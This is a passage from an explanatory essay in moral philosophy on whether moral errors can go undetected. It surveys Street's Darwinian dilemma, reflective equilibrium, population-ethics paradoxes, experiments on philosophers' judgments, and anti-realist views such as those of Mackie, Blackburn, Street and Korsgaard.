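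If moral facts help to cause progress, societies with different religions and economies should tend to change in the same direction, even if they had little contact with each other, and reforms should last longer than reversals. If power and fashion explain all of the change, its direction should depend on who happens to hold power, and societies that copy a dominant neighbour should copy its bad norms as readily as its good ones.

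To test these predictions, we have to decide which changes are progress, and we judge that by the moral views history gave us. If slaveholding societies had come to dominate the world, their historians might have described the end of abolitionism as progress and credited the moral facts. A fair test therefore needs a standard that does not depend on who won. How well a norm serves everyone it affects is a reasonable candidate, and it would let us count cases on both sides. But it would also bring back Railton's problem, because the evidence would show which norms serve people's interests and last, and we would still need a moral argument to call them right. Luco also claims only that moral facts are partly responsible for some changes, so almost no single reversal could refute him.

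### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Harman thought that upbringing could explain our moral judgements without moral facts. Evolution offers a deeper explanation that also doesn't need moral facts. In *Moral Explanations of Moral Beliefs*, Tilley (2020) notes that several recent arguments against moral knowledge are variations on Harman's idea. Sharon Street made one of the most influential arguments from evolution in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006).

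Street starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Nearly everyone thinks that survival is good and that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures with these attitudes tend to leave more descendants. Darwin had already suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people were raised like hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

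Street asks moral realists how truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes are related to the forces that shaped our attitudes, and thinks both possible answers are bad for them.

Sharon Street argues that if natural selection shaped our values in ways unrelated to moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to be anywhere near it. Careful reflection doesn't help much, in her view, because when we reflect we judge some of our values by others, and selection influenced those too.

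Suppose instead that evolution favored the ability to grasp moral truths, because ancestors who had it survived better. This is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not it was true that they ought to care for them. The truth of the belief adds nothing to this explanation, much as the wrongness of burning the cat added nothing to Harman's explanation.

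Street concludes that realism is false and that moral truth depends on our own evaluative attitudes. Realists have tried several ways out:

- David Enoch (2010) proposes a third factor that links our beliefs to the truth. Assume that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures that value survival, so their beliefs will tend to be right, although the moral truth didn't cause the beliefs and the beliefs didn't make it true.
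- Derek Parfit argued that evolution gave us a general ability to respond to reasons, and that we can use it to reach moral truths that selection never favoured. People do the same in higher mathematics, which did nothing for anyone's survival on the savannah.
- David Copp (2008) defends a naturalist version of realism in which moral truths depend on what a society needs. Selection and culture would then have some tendency to lead us towards them.
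- Katia Vavova (2014) questions the test itself. If we may not rely on any of our moral beliefs, we have no idea what the moral truth is like, and so no reason to think that evolution led us away from it. If we may rely on some of them, we can check the rest and find that evolution hasn't done too badly.

Street's main objection to the third-factor reply is that it relies on a moral assumption to defend the reliability of our moral beliefs. Darwin's bees could likewise assume that killing brothers is good, note that selection had led them to value it, and conclude that their moral beliefs are reliable. Enoch can say that the bees would be wrong and we are right, and perhaps that is so, but the bees would say the same about us. Parfit's reply avoids this problem only if moral reasoning can reach conclusions independently of the attitudes it starts from. Mathematical proofs hold whatever anyone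 feels, but it is much less clear what plays that role in ethics.

Vavova's reply is harder to dismiss, since nobody can justify trusting their eyesight without eventually using their eyes either. But people with bad eyesight can notice the problem when they walk into furniture. If it were wrong for the bees to kill their brothers, they could carry on for a million years without noticing, because the hive would still do very well.

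### What observation could reveal on each view

If Harman's second premise is right, observation can correct only the factual beliefs behind a moral judgement. The passer-by might withdraw his accusation after discovering that the cat was a stuffed toy, but he could never discover by looking that burning a real cat was fine. This would change if somebody found a convincing way to define moral facts in terms of natural ones. People could then investigate wrongness as they investigate facts about the average American.

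On Sturgeon's account, observation can reveal moral error, but only to people whose moral outlook is already roughly right, so it is least useful to the people who most need correcting. A reasonably decent person who believes that a certain prison is humane may visit it, be horrified, and rightly conclude from her horror that she was wrong. A slave-owning planter sees the same kind of evidence every day, but his background beliefs are so bad that he doesn't see it as a sign of error, much as a physicist with a hopeless theory would misread every trail in a cloud chamber.

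Railton's signal can reach someone like the planter, because a strike costs him money whatever he thinks of the strikers. But he will learn only that his arrangements are expensive, and he may respond by making concessions or by whipping the strikers. The signal also comes only from people whose discontent can harm somebody's interests. Luco's signal is slower still. Historians might detect it by comparing many societies over centuries, which would be little help to anyone who wants to know whether a present practice is wrong.

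If Street's argument is right, realists can expect the least help from observation. Widespread agreement would not reassure them, since the same selective pressures shaped everyone who agrees. Enoch and Copp can argue that our moral beliefs are probably close to the truth, but each has to rely on a moral assumption, and no observation would reveal a mistake in it.

Some realists accept this without concern. Tilley lists Thomson, Russ Shafer-Landau and Enoch among those who argue that we can know moral facts even if those facts explain nothing in nature. In their view, it is a mistake to expect observations to contradict a false moral belief, and only the person's other beliefs could do so.

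## Inconsistency and counterexamples as signs of error

A false moral belief can contradict something else the same person believes, even if nothing that happens ever contradicts it. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, so people who find a contradiction in their moral views know that at least one of those views is wrong. This is the clearest exception to the third premise of the argument that moral errors go unnoticed. Moral philosophers do much of their work by looking for such contradictions.

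### Rawls's procedure

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the standard version of the method its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later developed it. People who follow it adjust their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. As a procedure, it goes roughly like this:

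1. Collect considered judgments, meaning moral judgments that a person makes when well informed, calm, and with nothing to gain or lose from the answer.
2. State general principles that would account for those judgments.
3. Look for conflicts between the principles and the judgments.
4. Where there is a conflict, revise whichever side seems less credible on reflection.
5. Widen the search to rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology and economics. Then go back to the third step.

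People who stop at the fourth step reach a narrow equilibrium, which mostly tidies up the opinions they started with. The fifth step leads to a wide equilibrium, and a person may change their mind completely in reaching it. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this step, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

An angler might think it is wrong to hurt a dog for fun but fine to hook a trout for fun and put it back. She explains that hurting the dog is wrong because nobody should cause an animal serious pain merely for fun. Then she reads good evidence that trout feel pain, and her principle now implies that her fishing is wrong too.

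She tries a narrower principle, that nobody should hurt mammals for fun, and it fits both of her judgments. A friend then asks her about plucking a live parrot for fun. She is sure this would be wrong, but a parrot isn't a mammal. The parrot is a counterexample, a case where a principle gives a verdict that its supporter can't accept. She could change the principle to "mammals and birds", but the only reason she can find for leaving out fish is that she likes fishing.

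So she consults other moral theories. Utilitarians hold that pain counts equally whoever feels it. Some contract theorists hold that people owe moral duties only to those who can make agreements with them. Their theory would permit fishing, but it would also mean that she owes the dog nothing. She is less willing to accept that than to give up fishing, so she sells her rods.

Another angler could start with the same judgments but be more confident that fishing is acceptable, and so conclude that hurting an animal is wrong only when it shows a cruel character. His views might be just as consistent as hers. They can compare their reasoning and find where they diverged, but they can't use the procedure to determine which of them made the mistake.

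Daniels also required background theories to have some support apart from the judgments they are supposed to back up. The angler might defend fishing by adopting a theory on which fish have no minds, but if she believes the theory only because it permits fishing, it gives her no more support than she already had.

### The mere addition paradox

In population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people, philosophers have found contradictions among beliefs that nearly everyone finds attractive. The best known, Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compares three possible populations. The welfare numbers here are illustrative, and zero marks a life that is neither worth living nor worse than nothing.

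| Population | People | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million, plus 1 million others | 100 for the first million, 50 for the others |
| B | 2 million | 80 |

In A+, the original million live exactly as well as they do in A. The extra people have good lives, and they live somewhere else, so neither group has treated the other unfairly. Many people find all four of these claims plausible:

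1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because its people are better off on average (80 against 75) and more equal.
3. If one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
4. A is better than B, because everyone in A has a better life than anyone in B.

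These claims can't all be true. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then by the third claim A is better than A+, which contradicts the first claim.

A life at 80 is still very good, but giving up the fourth claim can lead to a conclusion that is harder to accept. Suppose that adding the extra people leaves things at least as good as before, which is slightly stronger than "not worse" because it rules out the possibility that the two outcomes cannot be ranked. Then B is better than A. Anyone who accepts this can repeat the step from B, each time doubling the population and cutting everyone's welfare by a fifth. After 21 rounds there are about 2.1 trillion people, each with a welfare of about 0.9, and by the same reasoning this is better than a million people at 100. Parfit called a result of this kind the Repugnant Conclusion, and he admitted in the book that he had not found a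 theory that avoids it without absurdities of its own.

Philosophers have tried giving up each of the other claims. Larry Temkin questions the third. People who rank populations by average welfare reject the first, since the extra people lower the average from 100 to 75. But their view has its own counterexample. If everyone alive is in agony at −100, their view implies that adding more people in agony at −90 is an improvement, because it raises the average. Michael Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and argues that our intuitions about enormous numbers are unreliable. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists agreed in print that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.

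At most three of the four claims are true, so the probabilities a consistent person gives them can add up to at most 3. Someone who was 95 percent sure of each has a total of 3.8 and has to reduce it by at least 0.8. They could lower all four to 75 percent, or keep three at 95 percent and lower the fourth to 15 percent. The contradiction limits the total but doesn't determine how to divide the reduction among the claims.

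FIGG's engineers faced the same kind of contradiction when their computer models gave different values for the force on the Miami bridge's joint. The collapse showed which models were wrong, but no one can test whether population B is worse than A by creating B and observing the result.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

A reader might hope that the paradox comes from some quirk of Parfit's example. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has made that much harder to believe by proving a series of impossibility theorems. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he proved that no way of ranking populations meets all of these conditions (simplified a little here):

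- If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.
- A tiny gain for one person can't justify turning any number of excellent lives into barely good ones.
- A slight loss to the best-off person can be worth it if it raises enough worse-off people nearly to that person's level.
- Some additions of people with terrible lives are no better than adding any number of people with good ones.
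- Adding enough people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding a certain number of people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

Each condition is weaker than the claims in Parfit's paradox. For example, someone can accept the last condition and still think that enough barely good lives would outweigh a few excellent ones, as long as nobody's life was terrible. The proof also doesn't assume that welfare can be added up like money, so a person can't avoid its result by saying that Parfit's numbers are meaningless.

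They can still question the background assumptions. Arrhenius assumes, for instance, that a finite series of slight steps leads from an excellent life down to one barely worth living. Someone who thinks value drops sharply somewhere in the series can reject this assumption and keep all five conditions. Many people find that hard to accept, but they also find it hard to reject any of the five.

The theorem exposes a real error. Before anyone proved it, a careful person could have gone a lifetime mistakenly believing that the five conditions and the assumptions behind them were all true. But the more conditions a theorem has, the less doubt it requires about each one. With five conditions and the background assumptions taken for granted, a person can consistently, if uncomfortably, think each condition is probably true and remain 80 percent sure of it, compared with 75 percent in Parfit's case.

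### Consistent beliefs from a bad start

Comparing beliefs exposes an error only if the mistaken belief conflicts with another one. A planter who gives enslaved people no moral weight, and whose other beliefs all agree with that, will find no contradiction. If he also believes that every human being's interests count, his beliefs do conflict, but he can resolve the conflict either by freeing the people he enslaved or by deciding that they aren't fully human. Some defenders of slavery denied that Africans were fully human, which made their views more consistent but still wrong.

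Richard Brandt stated the general objection in 1979. He wrote that nobody had given any reason to think that how strongly a person initially believes a moral claim corresponds to how credible the claim is. If it doesn't, the procedure may only organise the person's prejudices.

In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath consider the judgment that killing people at random is morally required. Rawls's conditions concern a person's state of mind and circumstances but don't restrict what he may conclude. Someone could be calm and well informed, have nothing to gain, and still make this judgment with complete confidence. He could then find principles that fit it and reach equilibrium. Hardly anyone would say he was justified in killing people at random.

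One remedy would be to exclude unjustified judgments from the start. Most defenders of the method reject this because it requires standards for which judgments are justified, and the method is supposed to help us work those out. Filtering can also remove useful judgments. Rawls suggested setting aside judgments that a person makes with hesitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone on the far right who is faintly attracted to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. If he discards his hesitant judgments, he loses the ones most likely to correct his views.

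Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that the objection works mainly against the narrow kind. T. M. Scanlon locates the justification in the process of examining judgments and perhaps changing them. To take that process seriously, someone who believes he has a duty to kill at random would have to explain why killing is required when injuring people isn't, and how the duty fits with everything else he believes about human beings. He would also have to answer every argument against it. The defenders say that someone who has done all this typically has a more credible view than someone whose opinions are half-formed and contradict each other.

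That is probably true of most people, who start with a mixture of good and bad judgments. The angler cared about the dog, and this eventually gave him a reason to question his judgment about trout. The reply is much weaker for someone whose bad judgments support each other, because wide reflection gives him more to consider but he still decides what to make of it.

Defenders also compare the random killer to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. Nobody blames scientific procedure for this. But a creationist geologist looking for oil will keep finding rocks where, on his theory, they shouldn't be. He can explain them away, with difficulty, and his colleagues can see him doing it. The random killer, like the planter, makes no observations that conflict with his beliefs in this way.

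Scanlon also points out that we can accept that someone has followed the method conscientiously without accepting that he is justified. We can therefore use the method without endorsing the killer, but it also follows that reaching equilibrium is not enough to show that a person has got rid of their errors. We think the killer is wrong because his conclusions conflict with *our* considered judgments, and he could say the same about us.

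### Experiments on philosophers' judgments

The procedure also needs judgments that stay stable while a person compares them. If someone's view of a case depends on which case they read first, some of the conflicts and agreement they find will result only from the reading order. Professional philosophers should be good at avoiding this, since they have spent years thinking about such cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups the same hypothetical moral cases in different orders. In Switch, a version of the trolley problem, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway vehicle onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, the person has to shove someone into the vehicle's path to save the five. Other pairs compared drunk drivers who did and didn't kill anyone, and snatching a drowning person's life vest with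 failing to offer one's own. All the groups showed order effects of similar size. Schwitzgebel (2011), summarizing the trolley results in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, reported a shift from 54 to 73 percent among philosophers, depending on the order, and from 50 to 75 percent among those with a PhD and a background in ethics.

In a larger follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, the person pulls a lever that drops someone onto the track. To test whether reflection would help, the researchers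 made half the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering and told them to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

People rated Switch 3.2 on average (slightly good) when they read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. This difference of 0.62 standard deviations is substantial for a change as small as reading order. Ratings of Push changed much less (0.18 standard deviations). As a result, 24 percent of people rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45 percent when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46 and 70 percent.

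These figures combine philosophers and everyone else, because the researchers found no reliable difference between them in how far the order moved their answers. Philosophers gave slightly steadier answers on the trolley pairs, but that could easily have been chance. People who waited and reflected took roughly twice as long, and the order affected their answers no less. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem, or expertise on it, were no steadier. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share rating the two cases alike went from 26 to 56 percent depending on the order, compared with 42 to 52 percent for the other philosophers. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

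The researchers also changed the wording of a choice while keeping the numbers the same. Some participants read that a disease will kill 800 people, and that one programme saves 200 for certain while another has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others read the same options described by how many would die. Among philosophers, 32 percent took the gamble when the options described people being saved, and 79 percent when they described people dying. For the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 percent.

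People's answers to their second question moved towards the answers that the opposite wording had produced in people who saw it first. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to answer the two versions differently. But if that explained the difference, the wording should have had the same effect on people's first and second answers.

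It is less clear whether the order of cases also affects philosophers' principles. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after one order of cases and 46 percent after the other. The doctrine holds that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect, which would explain why Push seems worse than Switch. The philosophers seemed to be fitting a principle to their judgments, as the procedure recommends, but those judgments depended on the order of the cases. In the 2015 study, however, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, so the effect did not replicate. That study did find that philosophers who had read Drop rather than Push were more likely to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally (32 percent against 22 percent).

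A questionnaire that takes a few minutes cannot reproduce years of reflection, and a philosopher writing a book on killing can reconsider her first answer as often as she likes. But the results for people who said their opinions were stable weaken this defence, because whatever reflection had produced those opinions had not made them stable.

Later work is a little more favourable to experts. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five scenarios, each with a different kind of framing. In one, a man could save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording made a significant difference only to laypeople, but one of the researchers acknowledged that this result would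 not remain significant after correcting for testing five effects at once. Across all five scenarios, framing affected philosophers somewhat less than laypeople, but not significantly so. Philosophers were clearly susceptible to a different framing, which described outcomes in terms of people being saved or dying. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, but that nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

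The order of the cases could affect philosophers in these studies without making any of them contradict themselves. Someone who read Switch first and rated it better than Push was consistent, and so was someone who read Push first and rated the two alike. The instability appeared only when researchers assigned hundreds of people to different orders and compared the groups, a test that a philosopher working alone can't run on herself. Defenders of wide equilibrium say she can use the findings by treating them as one more background theory and correcting for the bias. She would know that she might have judged Switch differently if she had read Push first, but the experiments don't show which order leads to the right answer.

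## Whether error can go undetected if morality depends on our attitudes

Moral realists who worry about hidden moral errors think everybody might be missing truths that don't depend on our attitudes. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, but most of their views also leave room for moral errors that nobody detects. This may seem surprising, because if moral claims depend on our attitudes, it is hard to see how we could all be wrong about them without noticing. How it could happen depends on what a moral error is, and anti-realists disagree about that.

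### Error theory

J. L. Mackie began the first chapter of *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) by stating that there are no objective values. He thought that people who call cruelty wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that this gives everyone a reason to avoid it. He concluded that such claims are false because nothing in the world fits that description. On this view, people who make rival claims about what is wrong are like astrologers who disagree about how Saturn affected a marriage, because none of them can be right.

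Error theory applies to positive moral claims, meaning claims that something is right, wrong or owed. On this view "slavery is wrong" is false, and so is "masters have a right to their slaves". An error theorist has to agree with the planter that the suffering of enslaved people gave nobody a moral reason to do anything, though only because nothing gives anybody a moral reason of the kind Mackie meant. The error theorist would add that people who ran away from the planter did him no wrong. Hopster (2017) describes error theory broadly enough to include philosophers who think positive moral judgments are unjustified rather than false. On that version, some of these judgments might be true, but nobody would have good grounds for believing them.

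On Mackie's view, people make one general moral error, believing that anything is right or wrong at all, rather than many separate ones. If he was right, nearly everyone who has ever lived has made this error, yet farming and courts have carried on as usual, with no signal that anything was wrong. If he was wrong, error theorists are making a mistake that is just as hard to notice.

A young Swiss guest of the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare read a novel by Camus and decided that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that his despair rested on a confusion, because to say something matters is only to express concern about it, and the young man was obviously concerned about various things. Derek Parfit thought that the guest had understood the word but was mistaken, because suffering objectively matters. Kahane (2017), in *If Nothing Matters*, points out that Mackie left a third possibility. "Matters"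 might mean what Parfit thought it did, while Hare was right that nothing matters objectively. The guest would then have made no mistake, and we could not be overlooking some terrible wrong, because there would be no wrongs.

Mackie still thought people needed moral rules, mainly to make up for their limited sympathy for each other. When a rule does this badly, the resulting quarrels and injuries are easy to observe. But a rule can also work well for everyone with the power to start a quarrel and very badly for everyone else, and then its failure may not cause any quarrels.

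### Relativism

According to simple relativism, a moral claim is true in a society if that society's accepted norms support it. In a society that accepts slavery, "slavery is permissible" is true. An individual can be wrong about this and can find out by asking other members of the society. But the society's basic norms cannot be mistaken, because there is no further standard to judge them by.

If moral truth depends on what enough people in a society accept, the most worrying hidden errors disappear. But this would also mean that the first people to condemn slavery in a society that accepted it were saying something false, and became right only when enough others agreed with them. Most people find it hard to believe that these abolitionists were mistaken.

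Simple relativism also leaves more room for error than it seems to, because a society can be wrong about which norms it accepts. In 1860, about 57 percent of the people in South Carolina were enslaved. If a society's norms are the ones most of its members accept, slavery was very probably wrong by South Carolina's own standards. The slaveholders didn't discover this because they consulted only each other. A relativist can avoid this result by counting only the opinions of citizens, or of people with power, but then needs a reason to leave the others out, and whether enslaved people's opinions should count was part of what they and the slaveholders disagreed about.

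If morality depends on a society's attitudes, a mistake about what those attitudes are would be a factual error about people's opinions, and an honest survey could expose it. Norms can also depend on false beliefs about the world. A society might accept bear-baiting only because its members think bears feel nothing, while also accepting a more basic norm against causing pain for fun. Relativists who appeal to the norms a society would accept if it knew the relevant facts can say that bear-baiting was wrong there all along.

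### Expressivism and Egan's objection

Expressivists think that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describing facts. Simon Blackburn has tried to show that an expressivist can still talk about moral truth, knowledge and mistakes much as a realist does. He calls this project quasi-realism.

Error is an obvious difficulty for Blackburn, since disapproval doesn't seem to be something that can be false. He responds by explaining what people are doing when they wonder whether they are wrong. A judge might approve of five-year sentences for burglary, though she has never visited the prison or read the research on reoffending, and a burglar robbed her own house last year. When she thinks "I might be wrong about this", she is thinking that she might change her mind if she were better informed, calmer or more sympathetic. A mistaken attitude, roughly, is one she would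 abandon after such improvements.

On this account, the judge could easily be wrong without knowing it. If she never visits the prison, she will never have the reaction that would have changed her mind, and her courtroom may still run without problems.

Andy Egan objected in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that the account breaks down for the most serious errors. Call a belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead them to give it up. A fundamental error is a belief that is stable and nevertheless wrong. Egan's argument can be put like this:

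1. If Blackburn is right, for one of the judge's moral beliefs to be mistaken is for it to be one she would abandon after improvement.
2. She would not abandon a stable belief after any improvement.
3. So she can know, before examining any particular belief, that none of her stable moral beliefs is mistaken.
4. Other people may have stable moral beliefs that contradict hers, and she will think those beliefs are mistaken.
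5. So she has a guarantee against fundamental error that, as far as she is concerned, other people lack.

Suppose that her brother thinks criminals ought to suffer even when it does nobody any good, that she thinks this is barbaric, and that both beliefs are stable. She can conclude that her brother is fundamentally wrong and that she couldn't be. Her brother can use the same reasoning to conclude that she is fundamentally wrong and that he couldn't be. A planter whose indifference to enslaved people would survive everything he counted as an improvement could also conclude that he couldn't be fundamentally wrong.

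If Egan is right, expressivists have a peculiar problem with the argument that moral errors go unnoticed. Fundamental errors are the ones that reflection wouldn't expose, and on the expressivist view, people could make sense of others making such errors but not of making them themselves.

Blackburn replied in 2009 that his account was meant to explain the state of mind of someone who worries that she might be mistaken, and that he had never offered a definition of being mistaken. Whether a moral belief is mistaken is itself a moral question, and an expressivist answers it by thinking about the subject, such as burglary or punishment, rather than about her own psychology. The claim "if my belief is stable, it is true" would therefore be another moral opinion, one that expresses complete trust in one's own outlook. Expressivism doesn't require anyone to have that much trust.

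This is a good reply to the charge that expressivists must think themselves infallible. It is less clear whether the reply explains what the judge would be worried about if she suspected that a stable belief was wrong, since she already accepts that no improvement she would recognise could change her mind. She might suspect that her idea of an improvement is itself defective. But on Blackburn's account, that means thinking she would revise the idea if she were improved, so the same difficulty returns. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), Michael Ridge also finds it unclear whether Blackburn's standard explanation extends to fundamental errors.

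James Lenman gives a moral response to Egan's worry in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), arguing that it can be eased by thinking about smugness as a vice and humility as the opposing virtue. A judge who values humility has a moral reason to keep listening to her brother, however stable her own views are. Listening should make her better at finding ordinary errors, but it helps less with fundamental ones, because by definition she would keep those beliefs however carefully she listened.

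### Constructivism and the coherent Caligula

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), much of constructivism's appeal comes from its promise of objective truths that don't depend on our actual judgments. That independence makes error possible, because what someone accepts now may differ from what they would accept from the right standpoint.

Sharon Street, who put the Darwinian dilemma to realists, defends Humean constructivism, a version of the view that morality depends on our attitudes. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street 2010) argues that philosophers should define constructivism by the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who values things, rather than by a procedure such as an imagined agreement. On this view, a claim about what a person has reason to do is true if it follows from that person's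 own practical standpoint. The blog post *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010) explains this as the claim withstanding scrutiny from the person's other judgments about reasons.

Suppose a man thinks he has no reason to visit his mother in hospital. He also thinks that people ought to visit their friends in hospital, and that he owes his mother more than he owes any friend. Unless something else he values explains the exception, his first judgment conflicts with his other views, so he is wrong by his own standards. He may never put these thoughts together, and so never discover the error.

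Street thinks some standards of consistency are part of the idea of taking something to be a reason, so she doesn't need to bring in an outside standard to reach this verdict. If a woman claims to have a decisive reason to catch the noon train and knows she must leave now to catch it, but sees no reason at all to leave, she doesn't really accept that she has a decisive reason to catch the train.

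Different people start with different values, so their reasons can differ too. The standard example, from Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows all the facts, and his values are consistent with one another. On Street's view, he has good reason to torture people and makes no mistake in doing so. We have excellent reasons to stop him, but those reasons come from our values, not his.

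Street accepts this consequence. She argues that such characters seem less absurd once we describe them fully, and that an ideally coherent Caligula would be so unlike any human being that we should not expect to have firm intuitions about him. She takes the same approach to Parfit's imaginary man who cares about pain except when it will occur on a future Tuesday. If his preferences change at midnight, so that he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day, Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively at war. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post critical of Street, proposes an interpretation of the man that differs from the two she considers.

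On the Humean view, Caligula's cruelty isn't an error for him, so it can't be an undetected one. The view therefore rules out hidden error in the case where many people would most want to say that somebody had gone wrong. Unlike Caligula, many real slaveholders professed a religion that taught them to love their neighbours, and they resented anyone who tried to control their own lives. Street can say that slaveholding was a mistake for any slaveholder whose other values implied that it was wrong, and that many of them never noticed.

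Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks she can show that every one of them was mistaken. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) goes roughly as follows:

1. A person who reflects on an impulse needs to endorse it as a reason before she can act on it.
2. She does this in the light of some identity that she values, such as being a doctor or a mother.
3. She could give up any one of these identities, but she needs to have some, because she is a creature who needs reasons to act.
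4. So whenever she treats something as a reason, she is already valuing herself as that kind of creature. Korsgaard calls this valuing her humanity.
5. Reasons are public in the way that the meanings of words are, so she must also value the humanity of other people.

If Korsgaard's argument works, even Caligula is committed to respecting his victims. As Walden describes the dispute, Korsgaard thinks moral duties can be constructed from every practical point of view, while Street denies that practical reasoning as such commits anyone to much. The last step of the argument looks the weakest, because Caligula could agree that he has to value his own humanity and still ask why that obliges him to value anyone else's.

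Korsgaard's view leaves a lot of room for hidden error. Each slaveholder would have been wrong by his own standards, and in principle he could have discovered this by reasoning alone. But he would have had to follow an argument that professional philosophers still can't agree is sound after decades of study, so people are unlikely to notice the inconsistency and correct their views.

Building on Street's view, Hopster develops an intermediate position that explains moral objectivity without requiring truths independent of everyone's attitudes. On this view, a claim's objectivity depends on whether it holds from many different standpoints. "Torturing people for fun is wrong" might be objective among human beings, even if it isn't true for Caligula. Nobody has checked whether this claim follows from every human being's values.

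### Human inventions with unknown consequences

People can be wrong about something they invented without noticing. Humans made up the rules of chess, and those rules alone determine which side can force a win. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive position in which a king and knight seemed able to hold out against a king and two bishops, and chess players accepted for more than a century that it was a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson used a computer to work through every possible position with those pieces and found that the bishops could win.

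Moral errors could stay hidden in a similar way on Blackburn's, Street's and Korsgaard's views. Nobody ever observes what a person would think after ideal reflection, even if it depends entirely on that person. People sometimes change their minds after reading a book or visiting a prison, but this is only weak evidence of where further reflection would take them, because the next book might change their minds back.

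Thompson could finish the job because chess has complete and explicit rules. Nobody can write down the rules for improving a person's values, and different ways of improving them may lead to different results. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises this problem for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Much of what he says also applies to Blackburn and Street.

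In one of Carlsmith's examples, Giovanni has three intuitions:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three together are not. Suppose Giovanni considers them one at a time and accepts each unless it contradicts what he has already accepted. He will then reject whichever he considers last. Depending on the order, he will end up thinking that he may let the child drown, that he has to give his suit money away, or that the child's distance makes a difference. With ten unconnected conflicts like this one, he could reach 3¹⁰ = 59,049 consistent outlooks from the same starting point.

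Carlsmith imagines that Giovanni would give up the third intuition if he had to choose. If Giovanni held it much less firmly than the others, the order might make no difference. But in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order in which philosophers read two trolley cases affected their judgments, so we can't assume that longer reflection would be free of such effects.

Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right process:

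- We could give the person full information. This would correct any factual mistakes, but Giovanni might already know everything about suits and drowning children and still have to decide which intuition to drop.
- We could use the process that the person currently favours. But people are often torn about how to reflect, and this would also make them infallible about the process itself. Someone might happily choose one that locked in their present prejudices.
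- We could use the process that the person would favour after going through it. This is too easy to satisfy, because a successful brainwashing would leave its victim convinced that brainwashing was the way to see the light.

He illustrates the difficulty with a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that reading it would make her an egoist too, and that she would then be glad she had read it. Her altruism is a mistake if ideal reflection includes reading the novel, but may be fine if it doesn't. She already knows what she would think after reading it, so asking that doesn't help her decide whether her altruism is a mistake.

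Different ways of reflecting might all lead to roughly the same place, a possibility Carlsmith takes seriously. Even without full agreement, he expects some patterns. For example, he thinks few versions of him would end up devoting their lives to producing as much helium as possible. This suggests a cautious standard for error, on which a belief is definitely mistaken if the person would abandon it on every reasonable way of reflecting, and definitely not mistaken if they would keep it on all of them. For beliefs in between, there may be no answer about whether they are mistaken. Someone with a definitely mistaken belief could feel just as confident as someone whose belief falls in between, and neither could go through every way of reflecting to find out which case was theirs.

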